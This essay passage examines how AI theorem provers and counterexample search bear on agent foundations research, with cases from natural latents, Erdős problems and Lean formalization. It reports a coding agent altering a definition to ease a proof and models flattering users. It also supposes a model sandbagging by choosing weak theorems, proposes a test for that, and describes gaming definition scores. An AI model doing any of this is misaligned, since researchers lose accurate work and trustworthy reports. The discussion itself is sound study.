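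Now redraw the result from the report alone. Whenever the report is heads, Λ′ is a win about half the time, even if the coin was really tails. To someone who saw tails, a win has a probability of about one in two million, so learning that the assistant reported heads changes their expectations enormously. The report now adds about 5.1 millionths of a bit on average, which is just over 10ε. If the assistant makes a mistake once in a trillion times, the factor is about 20, and it grows without limit as mistakes become rarer. (The theorem assumes that every combination of values has a positive probability, but replacing the zeros in this example with extremely small numbers hardly changes the result.)

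The faulty proof shrank all the errors by the same factor, then used an approximation that works only when the ratio of two probabilities is close to 1. Shrinking two probabilities this way reduces the difference between them but leaves their ratio unchanged. For example, one in a million and two in a million differ by very little, but the second is still twice the first.

#### How people found the counterexample

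Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood, who refuted the theorem in October 2025, describe the episode in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (2026). They had spent about 20 hours studying the proof, partly to improve the factor of 9. Gillen writes in the comments on the resampling theorem that they felt confident of every step, but wanted numerical evidence for a smaller factor before trying to prove one. Their program instead found a factor above 10. Gillen assumed this was a numerical error and spent a full day looking for it. They then redid the calculation in the algebra software SymPy, which can keep as many digits as needed, and the violation remained. This led them to the faulty step.

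Wentworth and Lorell had run a numerical search before publishing and estimated that the true factor was about 8. They had also seen violations much like Gillen and Harwood's, with nearly all the probability on one outcome, but had dismissed them as numerical error. Lorell then helped strengthen the counterexamples until they showed that the factor had no upper limit. None of the four researchers has reported using AI to find the counterexamples.

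#### What replaced the claim

Language models helped with the repair. Wentworth and Lorell first conjectured a general rule about how errors add up when someone imposes several conditions in turn. Lorell's numerical search refuted the rule, but not a special case of it. After an evening's exchange with a language model, they had a proof that imposing the two redundancy conditions one after the other causes a total error no greater than the sum of the errors from imposing each alone.

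At the end of October 2025, Lorell proved a version of the resampling theorem that instead measures errors with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each of two distributions with their average. An outcome that is nearly impossible under one distribution is still at least half as likely under the average as under the other, so it can never count as more than one bit of surprise. This removes the problem of rare wins in the coin game. But Lorell found the new measure somewhat ad hoc and wanted a better reason to adopt it. Without one, the change looks a lot like monster-adjustment, since the main argument for the new measure is that the theorem holds under it.

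In January 2026 Gillen and Harwood still couldn't prove the larger conjecture, and suggested that an automated theorem prover might do so within a year or two. That August, after about a month of work with language models, Lorell published a Lean proof that there is always a strict variable whose total error is at most 1,771 times that of any stochastic one. Others soon helped reduce the factor to 96. Another researcher had written a formal statement of the conjecture by hand before seeing Lorell's, and confirmed that the proof also establishes that version.

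The proof settles the conjecture but so far explains very little. Lorell declined to write it out in prose, calling it unfit for people to read. A researcher trying to lower the factor argued that a proof with a nearly optimal factor would reveal much more about why the theorem is true. By contrast, the counterexample to resampling immediately showed that rare events caused the problem.

Claude Opus 5 refuted another variant. A reader had asked whether the theorem still holds if the strict variable must account for at least as much of what the observations share as the stochastic one does. Let X₁ be a fair coin flip and X₂ a copy of it that is wrong 10% of the time. The stochastic variable records X₁ with a probability of 1% and is otherwise blank. It accounts for 1% of what the observations share, and its redundancy error is only 0.0047 bits. A strict variable can't be random in this way.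 Its error is at least 0.47 bits, 100 times as much, unless it is always blank, in which case it accounts for nothing. Lowering the 1% raises the ratio without limit. The reader accepted the counterexample and turned to a weaker version.

### What a search can miss

A program can search for violations of a property only if someone has stated that property formally. It could report that CooperateBot is undominated, but it would flag this as a problem only if someone had already specified that an optimal agent must not be exploitable. It also couldn't identify which of the two lamp maps goes against the owner's purpose until someone stated that purpose formally.

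Infinite and uncomputable objects are also hard to search. PA has no finite models, so a finite model finder can never produce one. Nobody can run AIXI to see whether it misbehaves. The main guarantee for logical inductors applies only in the long run, so no finite record of bad prices could violate it. People have found counterexamples involving such objects, including a logical inductor that makes an agent take $5 instead of $10 forever, but they had to find them by reasoning. An AI prover can attempt the same kind of reasoning, but this wouldn't guarantee that it had covered every case up to some size, as an exhaustive finite search would.

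Failing to find a counterexample is only weak evidence that none exists, even for small, finite objects. The coin game exceeds the supposed limit of 9ε by only about 0.6 millionths of a bit, so a program that ignored differences below a millionth of a bit as rounding errors would have missed it. When Lorell published the Jensen–Shannon version, a reader had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write a program to look for counterexamples. The program found none, but the reader hadn't read the code and warned others not to rely on it.

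Gillen and Harwood searched much more carefully for the worst ratio between strict and stochastic errors. With two values per observation they found a maximum of about 1.82, and with three values about 1.79, after tens of hours of automated searching. They warned that their optimizer often got stuck on solutions that no small change could improve, and that this got worse as the number of values grew. Later work on the conjecture found the true maximum to be at least 1.948.

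## Whether AI systems can supply the definitions

Counterexample search can rule out a bad definition, but someone has to propose a definition before anyone can test it. People who doubt that AI provers will do much for agent foundations usually argue as follows:

1. Most of the difficulty in agent foundations is in finding the right definitions.
2. Current AI systems don't find good definitions.
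3. So AI provers will help the field only a little, however good they become at proving theorems.

Both premises are largely true, but the conclusion also assumes that making proofs easier to produce does not make good definitions easier to find.

### How much of the difficulty is in the definitions

In ordinary mathematics, the definitions are sometimes the hard part. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) describes what he considers the second-best theorem of his career. He knew it was true as soon as he thought of it, and the proof took only a few pages. The hard part was sensing that something like it should exist and finding a framework that made it easy to express. He found the framework by replacing the axioms of an existing algebraic theory with slightly more general ones. A 700-page book later used his new language, and he made his reputation by using one of the definitions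 to settle a classical conjecture. Bessis thinks the definitions were the better work, and complains that his profession treats them as "worth zero points". He also says that research isn't always like this.

In agent foundations, functional decision theory asks an agent to suppose that a mathematical function has a different output from its real one. Its proposers called the difficulty of doing this "technical rather than philosophical". In *A cat-belling problem for FDT*, posted on LessWrong, jessicata (2026) argues that the difficulty is also philosophical, because there are no facts about what would follow if a program returned something it doesn't return. In jessicata's view, the problem is therefore not well posed, and nobody can adequately formalize the theory. If that is right, a prover can't solve the problem, because there is no correct statement to give it.

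In another post, *From modal agents to simultaneous proof search* (28 November 2026), transhumanist_atom_understander finds the results about modal agents disappointing, partly because PrudentBot, the best performer, has such an odd form. The post suggests that the problem is how the 2014 paper defined these agents. The author dislikes the rule that an agent defects when it finds no proof, because a real program then needs a limit on proof length. The post proposes a simultaneous proof search instead. An ordinary computer could already settle contests between modal agents in 2014, so a faster prover would not have addressed this complaint.

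In other parts of the field, the main obstacle has been finding proofs. Wentworth and Lorell's conjecture about natural latents was stated exactly, and several people failed to prove it before Lorell did so using language models in August 2026. Levine's question about how long certain Löbian proofs have to be is just as exact. Logical counterfactuals are difficult mostly because of the definitions, while some questions about natural latents are difficult mostly because of the proofs, so a single answer for the whole field isn't very informative.

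### Kosoy's loop

In 2024, after DeepMind's AlphaProof did well on International Mathematical Olympiad problems, Vanessa Kosoy wrote in *Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform*, her page of notes on LessWrong, that much of agent foundations is a search for the right formalizations, but that "obtaining proofs is a critical arc in the loop". She thought that good provers could greatly speed up the field and might even decide whether it succeeds. In a footnote, she added that the benefit would keep growing until researchers had all the proof search they could use and other bottlenecks limited their progress.

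Researchers generally propose a definition, conjecture what follows from it, and try to prove or refute the conjecture. What they learn helps them revise the definition, and they repeat the process. For example, Wyeth and Hutter proved that joint AIXI can fail in a simple world, which led them to a partial repair and then to a more precise question about worlds that involve chance.

#### A two-stage calculation

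Suppose researchers spend a fraction d of their time on definitions and the rest on proofs. If proofs no longer take researchers any time and nothing else changes, a project that used to take one year takes d years, so research becomes 1/d times as fast.

| Share of time spent on definitions | Speed-up if proofs are free |
| --- | --- |
| 90% | 1.1 times |
| 80% | 1.25 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 25% | 4 times |

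If definitions take 80% of research time, even a perfect prover makes research only 25% faster, which is roughly what the sceptics expect. Computer engineers call this limit Amdahl's law.

*How AI is Changing the Nature of Mathematical Research* (Kearns and Roth, 2026) describes a real case to compare with the table. Kearns and Roth report that in the summer of 2025 they used AI tools to write a mathematical paper in three weeks instead of the usual months. If "months" means three, they worked about 4.3 times as fast. By the formula, the tasks AI couldn't take over would normally have filled at most 23% of their time. But Kearns and Roth study the theory of machine learning, where researchers can usually start from established definitions, and they gave the AI tools high-level sketches of the proofs. Researchers who first have to work out what an agent is would probably gain much less.

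#### What the calculation leaves out

Definitions and proofs affect each other when a researcher alternates between them, but the formula treats them as separate jobs. Suppose a researcher has to try ten definitions to find one that works. She spends eight weeks developing each definition and two weeks proving things about it, for a total of 100 weeks. If the proofs took no time and she otherwise worked as before, the total would be 80 weeks.

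However, because a test takes no time, she can now test a definition before developing it carefully. Suppose a rough draft takes her one week, and the prover refutes five of the bad definitions at that stage. Those five take 5 weeks and the other five take 40, so she finishes in 45 weeks and works 2.2 times as fast. Most of that gain comes from spending less time on bad definitions.

She may also lose time understanding what the prover found. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (Tao, 2026) describes problem solving as five successive stages: someone finds a proof, verifies it, and explains it, then other mathematicians digest and accept it, and eventually it becomes part of the standard theory. If only the early stages get faster, work piles up at the later ones. In the example, spending one week understanding each of the ten results raises the total from 45 weeks to 55 and reduces the speed-up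 to 1.8.

Readable proofs matter especially when researchers alternate between proving results and revising definitions, because the revisions come from learning why a proof works or fails. A proof that is unfit for people to read, like Lorell's Lean proof about natural latents, gives little guidance about what to define next. Counterexamples, such as the coin game, are usually easier to learn from.

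The numbers of weeks are invented, but they show that a sceptic has to believe both that finding definitions takes most of the time and that being able to test them quickly wouldn't change how people look for them.

### What researchers report

In March 2026 someone asked on LessWrong whether current AI systems were any help with agent foundations. The most detailed answer came from a colleague of David Lorell, presumably John Wentworth, who wrote that Lorell tried to hand work to language models at least once a day. According to the answer, the models were most useful as a kind of improved search engine, when they could find a relevant known fact. Occasionally a model combined a few such facts into a proof that was conceptually simple but technically dense. The models were almost always useless for anything novel, producing relevant-sounding words that made no sense together.

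Later, after Anthropic released Fable and OpenAI released Sol, another user asked whether these newer models were any different. That user had noticed no significant difference, but admitted to having become lazy about testing. Lorell apparently replied that the answer was still unclear and the tests were continuing, but that both models were definitely better at what earlier ones already did fairly well. Lorell's colleague added that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had recently begun to speed up their programming dramatically, although it still had mediocre taste.

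Reports like these go out of date quickly. By April 2025 Lorell had agreed with another user's impression that models were improving steadily at undergraduate programming tasks but much more slowly at unusual or technical ones. About a year later, models were writing many of the pair's experiments. AI help with the natural latents proof in August 2026 also went well beyond finding known facts, though people had already supplied the definitions and the conjecture.

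In *Cole Wyeth's Shortform*, Wyeth thinks the important difference is between exact and vague requests. The models do what he asks when he knows exactly what he wants, but otherwise they produce a lot of jargon and get nowhere. They criticize his ideas within his own field but praise his careless guesses outside it as brilliant. He says that using them six months earlier was like talking to a clever undergraduate who wanted a high grade, and that it is now more like talking to a distracted, egotistical professor who answers vague questions with a lot of impressive-looking mathematics.

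This is a serious problem for anyone who wants help finding definitions, because that search starts from a vague question. But Wyeth attributes the problem to alignment, saying that the models don't seem interested in helping with his research. If he is right, better training might fix it without making the models any better at mathematics. Wyeth has also underestimated AI before. He lost a bet about how quickly models would learn to complete long tasks, and wrote that the score that settled it surprised him.

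An older reply on the same page predicts that language models may become useful for proving or disproving conjectures, but not for coming up with new mathematical concepts. The first half has come true, on a scale few people expected. There is much less evidence for the second half, partly because people have put far less effort into testing it. Laboratories have spent heavily on famous conjectures, while most reports about definitions come from individuals using ordinary products. In *Are Frontier Reasoning Models useful on hard-to-verify problems?* (November 2026), Dagon asked whether anyone had spent serious resources on using powerful models for philosophical questions. Dagon had found the models helpful but not groundbreaking.

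The models also have less to learn from in agent foundations, because there is no body of settled work on agents comparable to the one in mathematics. Tao points out that AI succeeds in mathematics by learning from theories that people have developed and revised over centuries. A model that has read hundreds of good algebra textbooks has seen many examples of which definitions proved useful and why.

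### What the tests measure

Most tests of AI mathematicians give the system a finished question. In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and nine other mathematicians (2026) published ten questions they had solved in their own research, before putting the answers online. They divide mathematical research into choosing questions, developing theories and definitions, and proving answers, and say more explicitly than most that their test covers only proving, the "most well-specified" part.

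They use the Poincaré conjecture to explain what the test omits. Grigori Perelman's proof depended on William Thurston's new way of thinking about geometric objects and on Richard Hamilton's new kind of dynamics, which describes how such objects change. A test that started from Thurston's and Hamilton's work would measure only Perelman's contribution.

The people running a system can also supply some of the ideas. Anthropic's *LLMs Conjecture, Prove, and Challenge* (2026) reports that OpenAI tried the ten questions with an unreleased model and claimed six correct answers. For one of them, the prompt included the type of argument to try and a warning that the setup would need hard thought.

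The test became a formal benchmark with *First Proof Second Batch* (2026), which compared ChatGPT 5.5 Pro with three systems that academic teams had built around public models. Tao reports that at least one system passed on seven of the ten problems, at a cost of tens to hundreds of dollars per problem. The models tested date from May 2026 or earlier, and provers have since become much stronger. Even a perfect score would not rule out that AI systems are bad at finding definitions.

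One question in the first batch does require a definition. The system must define a version of the slice filtration, an existing construction from topology, for a more general setting and then prove a theorem about it. Experts can judge such a definition fairly easily, because it should agree with the old one in the original setting. This kind of work can be more than routine, since Bessis's best definitions also generalized an existing theory. But nobody has a satisfactory definition of "logical counterfactual" for a system to generalize.

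Abouzaid and colleagues call it essential to evaluate AI on the other parts of research too. Their method could be extended to definitions, because mathematicians have unpublished definitions as well as unpublished proofs. The organizers could describe the problem that led to a definition, collect proposals from AI systems, and have experts rate them alongside the mathematician's own without knowing which was which. The experts would have to rate each proposal on its usefulness rather than its similarity to the original, because several definitions can be equally good.

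### What AI systems have contributed so far

The clearest recent case of an AI system going beyond proof comes from particle physics. Physicists had long assumed that certain probabilities for collisions between gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, were zero in the simplest approximation. According to Anthropic, a team found a special arrangement of the particles in which these probabilities aren't zero. The team worked out the formulas by hand for small numbers of gluons, but they quickly became enormous. GPT-5.2 Pro simplified them, found a pattern and conjectured a short formula for any number of gluons. Another version of the model then derived the same formula and proved it in about 12 hours.

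The model supplied both the proof and the conjecture, a formula the physicists hadn't found themselves. But the physicists had chosen the problem, set up the framework and known where to look, partly because of earlier work by other physicists. They also gave the model exact answers for the small cases, which it could use to test any pattern. A researcher looking for a definition of agency has no such list of answers to test candidate definitions against.

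#### Definitions in code

AI systems also write definitions when they formalize existing work. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, from 2025, describes a project to formalize an old paper on concurrent programs, in which several tasks run at once. Galois is a company that specializes in software verification. The author of the post divides the job into five tasks:

- working out which concepts and theorems the theory needs
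- expressing those concepts in Lean
- breaking large theorems into smaller ones
- proving the individual theorems
- finding out why Lean has rejected something

The author first tried AI models built to prove single theorems, but found them unhelpful because other tasks were the most frustrating. Claude Code, a general coding agent, was much more useful.

In one case, a theorem turned out to be false because of how an earlier definition represented the data. The agent replaced the representation and rewrote the definitions and proofs that depended on it. Its first attempt failed, and the author supervised the second closely. This is a small version of Kosoy's loop, in which a failed proof leads to a better definition and an AI system does most of the work. But the paper had already specified what the definitions were supposed to mean.

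The agent's worst errors were conceptual mistakes that Lean accepted. The agent would write its misunderstanding into code comments and later rely on them. These mistakes were rare, but they took so long to undo that the author thought the project probably took longer than it would have by hand. More than 60% of the Lean code consisted of definitions, so the author trusted the proofs but had less confidence in the formalization as a whole. Current agents are much more capable, but someone still has to check what the definitions mean.

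#### Formalizing a whole theory

Min, He and colleagues (2026), in *Theory-Level Autoformalization*, want AI systems to formalize whole theories instead of isolated statements. They use Euclid's geometry to show how much this involves. The lowest layer contains basic notions, such as points and being on the same side of a line, with axioms about them. The next layer defines concepts such as angles and triangles. Notation, minor lemmas and tools for writing proofs come above that, and the main theorems can be stated only after all of this is in place. The best method they cite correctly formalizes 71.4% of the theorem statements, but only after people have built all the lower layers.

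In 2025, the Galois project used a coding agent to write definitions, and AI systems have since formalized much larger bodies of mathematics. Min and colleagues' claim that no current method even attempts the lower layers is therefore too strong if it includes coding agents. However, these systems started from theories that people had already worked out in ordinary language. They could similarly help formalize Vanessa Kosoy's or Sam Eisenstat's theories, but Kosoy or Eisenstat would still need to create the theory.

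Min and colleagues hope that formalization will eventually produce new concepts too. Once a large formal library exists, an AI system could look for structures that recur in different fields and turn them into new abstractions. Mathematicians did something similar when they introduced groups, which describe the symmetries of many objects. Évariste Galois used groups to prove that no general formula using only arithmetic and roots solves equations of the fifth degree. The plan is plausible for mathematics as a whole, but the literature on agents is small, so the most useful recurring structures might have to come from other fields.

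#### Borrowing a definition

Researchers in agent foundations often borrow definitions from other fields. *Agents Can Get Stuck in Self-distrusting Equilibria*, a post written during a research programme under Richard Ngo's guidance, treats one agent at different times as several players in a game. For these players, it adapts the definition of Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. It gives an example where the players keep punishing each other in a stable pattern.

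A language model with extensive knowledge of game theory could plausibly suggest many adaptations like this, but recognizing which of them captures something important about distrust is harder. In the published work, AI has often had a much smaller role. For example, jessicata discloses using Claude Opus 5.5 for light edits after finishing a first draft about logical counterfactuals.

### Whether anyone can score a definition

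Developers can train a prover on its own successes because a proof assistant reliably identifies them. Kosoy made this point in 2024 in reply to Leon Lang, who worried that research on provers would also improve AI reasoning in general. She said that outside mathematics there is no comparably easy way to generate large amounts of reliably labelled training data. Another commenter, Bogdan Ionut Cirstea, expected AI to help with research ideas and literature reviews in agent foundations. Kosoy agreed about the literature reviews but was sceptical that AI would help with ideas.

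Training on proofs might help with definitions indirectly. Min and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Pang and colleagues in which training a model only on mathematics also improved its reasoning in other subjects. Developers could also reward good definitions more directly, using some of the signs people already rely on to judge definitions.

One sign of a good definition is that it holds up under testing. Developers could score a proposed definition by adding points for each test case it gets right and subtracting points for each counterexample that a prover finds. They would have to keep some test cases secret, or an AI system could add an exception to its definition for each case it had seen.

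Fruitfulness is another measure. Suppose a definition takes 200 lines of Lean to set up but shortens each of 30 existing proofs by 40 lines. The net saving is 1,000 lines. This measure works best in a field that already has many theorems, so it would be of little use for judging a new definition of agency. It can also miss benefits that arrive late, as when Bessis's definitions appeared in a book by other people.

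Developers could also reward agreement between definitions, like the agreement among the different definitions of computability. But real agreement is hard to tell from rewording. Min and colleagues describe a checker that treats two formal statements as equivalent only if a few simple methods can prove it. When this checker reports a match, it is right 98% of the time, but it finds only 48% of the true matches. Developers could reward agreement only between definitions that the checker can't match. But if it did no better on definitions, about half of rewordings would still pass as independent discoveries.

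A definition could do well on all these measures and still be wrong. Skolem's primitive recursive functions would have scored very well as a definition of "calculable" if the test cases had included nothing like Ackermann's function.

Training a system to maximize the score would make this worse. Tao cites Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. He thinks generative AI is especially likely to cause this, because it is good at finding the gap between a measure and what people wanted to measure. The First Proof mathematicians tried to close such a gap in advance. One of their questions asks for a "nontrivial" random process that settles into a given long-run pattern, and they had to add that its rules may not use certain formulas that describe the pattern itself. They could add this restriction because they already knew what a satisfactory answer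 looked like.

An imperfect score can still help decide which definitions people should look at. Suppose a model proposes 100 definitions, two of which are good, and an expert needs a day to judge each. Finding both takes up to 100 days. If a prover first eliminates 90 bad ones by showing they fail simple tests, the expert needs at most 10 days. A better prover can therefore make a mediocre source of definitions worth using. If none of the 100 is good, the expert finds that out in 10 days but still has no definition.

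## The risk of proving irrelevant variants

A researcher with an excellent prover but no good definition can still prove many theorems by working on whatever versions of the question the prover can handle. When proofs are easy to produce, researchers may start choosing questions because they are provable. They would then accumulate theorems without making progress on the original question.

Proving a variant can be useful. Mathematicians often solve a special case first because the method may extend to the general one. A variant is irrelevant if neither proving nor disproving it would change what anyone believes about the original question or how they work on it. A proof assistant checks only that a proof is valid, so people have to judge whether the theorem is relevant.

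A field can accumulate irrelevant theorems in at least four ways:

- Someone mistranslates the question into formal language.
- Someone adds an assumption that makes the proof work but removes the difficulty.
- Credit and funding go to results that people can count.
- Provers produce more than people can judge.

Nearly all the evidence comes from mathematics in general, where people have tried provers on far more problems. None of it measures how often provers prove irrelevant variants in agent foundations.

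### Misstated problems

The clearest count comes from Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*. In December 2025 they ran Aletheia, a Google DeepMind research agent that writes proofs in ordinary language, on the 700 Erdős problems that the online catalogue then listed as open. Aletheia's own checker picked out 212 answers as possibly correct, and mathematicians were able to grade 200 of them:

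| Grade | Answers |
| --- | --- |
| Wrong | 137 |
| Correct, but for an unintended reading of the problem | 50 |
| Correct for the intended problem | 13 |

So 50 of the 63 correct answers addressed the wrong question. Feng and colleagues call these "technically valid but mathematically meaningless". Eight of the other 13 problems already had solutions in the literature.

Most of the misreadings arose because nobody had given Aletheia the catalogue's conventions, such as which of two meanings a technical term had. Others came from mistakes in the catalogue or in Erdős's own papers. In Problem 75, about infinite graphs, Aletheia correctly solved a fairly hard problem that had been copied accurately from one of Erdős's papers. But Erdős had misstated his question in that paper, which the team learned only by consulting outside experts.

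Formal statements have similar faults. *Formal Conjectures*, the collection of problems written in Lean, has corrected 291 statements that didn't match their sources. In one, the definition of a polynomial with odd coefficients required every coefficient to be odd. But Lean gives every polynomial a coefficient for each power of x, and sets those beyond the highest power to 0. Since 0 is even, no polynomial met the definition, and any theorem about "every polynomial with odd coefficients" would have been true automatically.

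Human reviewers check every contribution, but a later audit of 100 statements, mostly solved problems and simple tests, found at least 14 unfaithful ones. Seven had changed slightly in meaning without becoming easier, four were impossible to prove, and three were weaker than intended.

Other projects have found the same kind of error. The system in *h1* (2026) proved eight targets from the collection, but two needed corrected statements first. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a benchmark of open problems, dropped its version of Vaught's conjecture. Roughly, the conjecture is that the number of different countable structures satisfying a theory is either countable or as large as the number of real numbers. The continuum hypothesis is that no size lies between those two, so anyone who assumes it can prove the formal version immediately, without learning anything about the structures.

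A single word can determine whether a problem counts as solved. Erdős Problems 125 and 741 asked about the "density" of certain sets, meaning the share of the numbers up to N that belong to the set as N grows. If that share never settles down, one can ask instead about the highest level it keeps returning to (the upper density) or the lowest (the lower density). Tsoukalas and colleagues found that their prover had solved both problems for the case where the share does settle. The wording was then changed to lower density for 125 and upper density for part of 741, and the prover solved those versions too. But *FrontierMath Erdős* notes that the lower-density version of that part of 741 is still open. It counts only four of the seven problems behind the team's nine solved statements as unambiguously resolved.

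A written proof can also differ from the one that Lean checked. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, asked GPT-6 Astra to put into Lean a false proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). The model returned a valid Lean proof with the correct factors. The theorem was true, but Lean had checked a different argument from the one the user wrote. Bastounis and colleagues found smaller mismatches in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work, including an estimate that needs four extra derivatives on paper and five in Lean, though they don't dispute OpenAI's theorem. Mismatches like these would matter in agent foundations because researchers there revise definitions by studying why a proof works, and they could end up studying an argument that nobody has checked.

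The four-in-five figure shouldn't be applied to agent foundations, because it comes from a list of old questions and a system that had no information about the list's conventions. A researcher who writes her own statement knows what she meant. But the people grading Aletheia could consult Erdős's papers and specialists in each problem. Agent foundations has no comparable authority on what "trustworthy successor" means, so misstatements there may be rarer but harder to detect.

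### Assumptions that remove the difficulty

Even a researcher who understands the question well can add an assumption because the proof needs it. A common assumption in the theory of ideal agents is that the truth is among the agent's hypotheses.

Suppose an agent predicts the tosses of a fair coin. It starts with three equally likely hypotheses, that heads comes up 10%, 50% or 90% of the time, and weights their predictions by their current probabilities. The agent then gives every sequence of tosses at least a third of the probability that the true hypothesis gives it. So however many tosses there are, the agent's total surprise is at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits more than that of someone who knows the coin is fair.

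If the true hypothesis is removed, the agent is left with two false ones, "90%" and "10%". Each head multiplies the odds of "90%" over "10%" by 9, and each tail divides them by 9. After 10,000 tosses, the numbers of heads and tails typically differ by several dozen, so the agent is almost certain of one of the two. Its extra surprise averages more than 7,000 bits. If the tossing continues, the agent will keep switching between near-certainty in one and near-certainty in the other.

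The theorem about the first agent is correct, and it is useful when the hypotheses include the truth. But an embedded agent can't store a complete model of its world, so people who study embedded agency want to know what happens in the second case. A prover asked for "a theorem about learning" could easily return the theorem about the first agent, and someone skimming a long list of conditions might not notice that one of them excludes the second case.

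Extra conditions are sometimes legitimate. When contributors to *Formal Conjectures* tried to formalize Erdős Problem 978, they found that the question needed several conditions missing from its original wording, such as that a certain number isn't a power of two. Those conditions exclude cases that Erdős never meant to include, whereas assuming that the agent's hypotheses include the truth excludes the cases that motivated the agent-foundations question.

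There is no comparable count of how often provers or their users add assumptions like this. The Manifund proposal to formalize AI safety research has the closest report. It describes catching a coding agent changing a definition to make a theorem easier.

### Credit for results that people can count

Academic mathematics rewarded theorems long before AI could prove them. In October 2026, 32 mathematicians met at Harvard's Center for Mathematical Sciences and Applications (CMSA) to discuss how the profession should adapt to AI. The *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (Harvard CMSA, 2026) says that theorem production has been the main measure of achievement for decades and has shaped hiring and promotion. *Mathematics of the Future* (Etingof and Gerovitch, 2026) describes an "ownership culture" centred on publication records and on who proved something first.

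This measure worked reasonably well while hard theorems usually required new ideas. In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, argued that the link between proving hard theorems and finding new ideas is breaking. Their declaration, which Tao (2026) posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, calls solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. They warn that mass-producing "true/false" statements could "destroy fertile ground instead of breathing life into new ideas".

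The evidence that effort gathers around convenient problems is stronger than the evidence that it leaves important ones. Erdős problems make up 45% of the statements in *Formal Conjectures*. About 62% of the statements concern number theory, while under 2% concern logic and foundations, the area closest to much of agent foundations. The maintainers acknowledge this bias and plan to draw on other fields.

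Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős catalogue, says that many of the problems AI solved were obscure and needed only simple changes to known techniques, with a few famous exceptions, including the unit distance problem. For *FrontierMath Erdős*, he chose 68 of the most interesting and difficult open problems before anyone ran the test. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of them and the four other systems solved none. Newer models may do better, but the result shows how much a success rate depends on who chooses the questions and when.

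Publication counts probably matter less in agent foundations than in a mathematics department, because much of the work appears on a forum and depends on grants. A funder who wants visible progress might still prefer ten theorems to one abandoned definition, but there is no direct evidence that funders of agent foundations do.

### More theorems than people can judge

In a Mastodon post, Tao describes mathematics as moving from "an era of proof scarcity to an era of proof abundance". The first round of the First Proof challenge, for example, drew more plausible solutions than experts or automated tools could readily check.

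Proof assistants do most of the verification, but they don't help anyone decide whether a theorem matters. Feng and colleagues spent most of their effort checking whether Aletheia's answers were new and whether they addressed the intended problem. As they checked, the number of apparently new solutions fell from nine to five. They say formal verification can't help with either task.

Scarcity also made people selective, because a mathematician who expected a proof to take six months had a strong reason to ask first whether the statement was worth proving. That reason is much weaker if, as Etingof and Gerovitch report, a language model can produce a decent result within an hour.

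The imbalance could be severe in a small field. Suppose one prover produces a plausible theorem about agents every hour, or 168 a week, and 30 researchers can each judge one a week. They would leave 138 unread every week and have to choose which ones to read before knowing which were relevant. Definitions might pile up in the same way. Tao told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AI has also driven the cost of generating ideas "down to almost zero", as The Decoder reported.

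### When a model chooses the statement

Asking a model to choose a theorem as well as prove it creates a further risk that the model will deliberately do weak work, for example because it objects to the purpose of the research.

A proof checker can detect a gap in a proof, but not a poor choice of statement. Suppose a researcher asks a model for the strongest theorem it can prove about when an agent should trust its successor. A model that was holding back could choose a weak theorem and prove it correctly. Lean would accept the proof because it can't compare the theorem with stronger ones the model could have chosen. If the researcher writes the statement herself, the model can still deliberately fail to prove it, and she may conclude that the problem is hard.

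Researchers could test for this behaviour by giving a prover the same theorems twice, once with names like "agent" and "successor" and once with meaningless names, and comparing how many it proves in each version.

### Reasons to worry less

Agent foundations was drifting toward tractable variants long before AI provers were any good. People studied programs with unlimited time to search for proofs, and oracles that nobody can build, partly because these idealizations allow clean theorems. The tiling theorem of Demski and colleagues rests on assumptions that exclude their own example of the red and green buttons. Some of these variants were useful. For example, the unlimited FairBot led to Critch's theorem about limited proof searches. But provers could make the drift worse, because someone who used to find one convenient theorem a year might now find one a day.

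When proofs take little effort to produce, people also find bad statements sooner, and there is good evidence for this. The maintainers of *Formal Conjectures* regularly run provers on the whole collection, and when they inspect the resulting proofs and disproofs, they mostly find errors in the statements. Solving the wrong variant can also help solve the intended one. Tsoukalas and colleagues' prover solved a problem from the mathematician Ben Green's list for real-valued functions, but Green explained that he had meant complex-valued ones. A numerical search then suggested a counterexample to the intended version, and the prover proved that it worked.

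However, people notice such errors mainly when a proof is suspiciously easy or when the statement turns out to be false. Half of the 14 unfaithful statements in the audit were at least as hard as the intended ones. Aletheia's answer to Problem 75 wasn't trivial either, so readers couldn't tell from its difficulty that the question was wrong. In agent foundations, a hard theorem about the wrong notion of trust could be mistaken for a major advance.

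Kosoy, who sees proofs as an essential part of the search for definitions, also argued in 2024 that provers are a comparatively safe way to use AI progress for alignment. She said that better proofs would do little to speed up AI capabilities, because theorems weren't driving that progress, and that provers would become more useful to alignment researchers as AI became more powerful. She was defending a hypothetical project that kept its techniques secret, and said that she didn't consider Google's parent company, Alphabet, a responsible actor. Large companies have since built powerful provers, and a small field that uses them probably adds little to the danger. But the field could still waste time using provers, even if she is right that they are safe to build and use.

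### Practical safeguards

The simplest safeguard is to write down what a theorem would settle before anyone tries to prove it. The note should give the original question, the exact formal statement, what the researcher would conclude from a proof or a disproof, and what would remain open. In the coin example, the original question is what an agent can learn about a world it can't fully model. A theorem that assumes the true hypothesis is on the list wouldn't answer that question, so the researcher can drop the theorem without trying to prove it. Levine's question about the length of Löbian proofs is a much better candidate, because either answer would affect whether limited versions of FairBot look practical.

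*AI and Human Approaches to Mathematical Problem Solving* (2026) has a table that could serve as a model, although its entries describe results that AI systems had already obtained. Each entry gives the precise statement beside the limits of the claim. The Navier–Stokes entry, for example, covers only the version of the problem in which an outside force may act on the fluid. Writing the note in advance also prevents anyone from inventing a reason for the theorem's importance afterwards.

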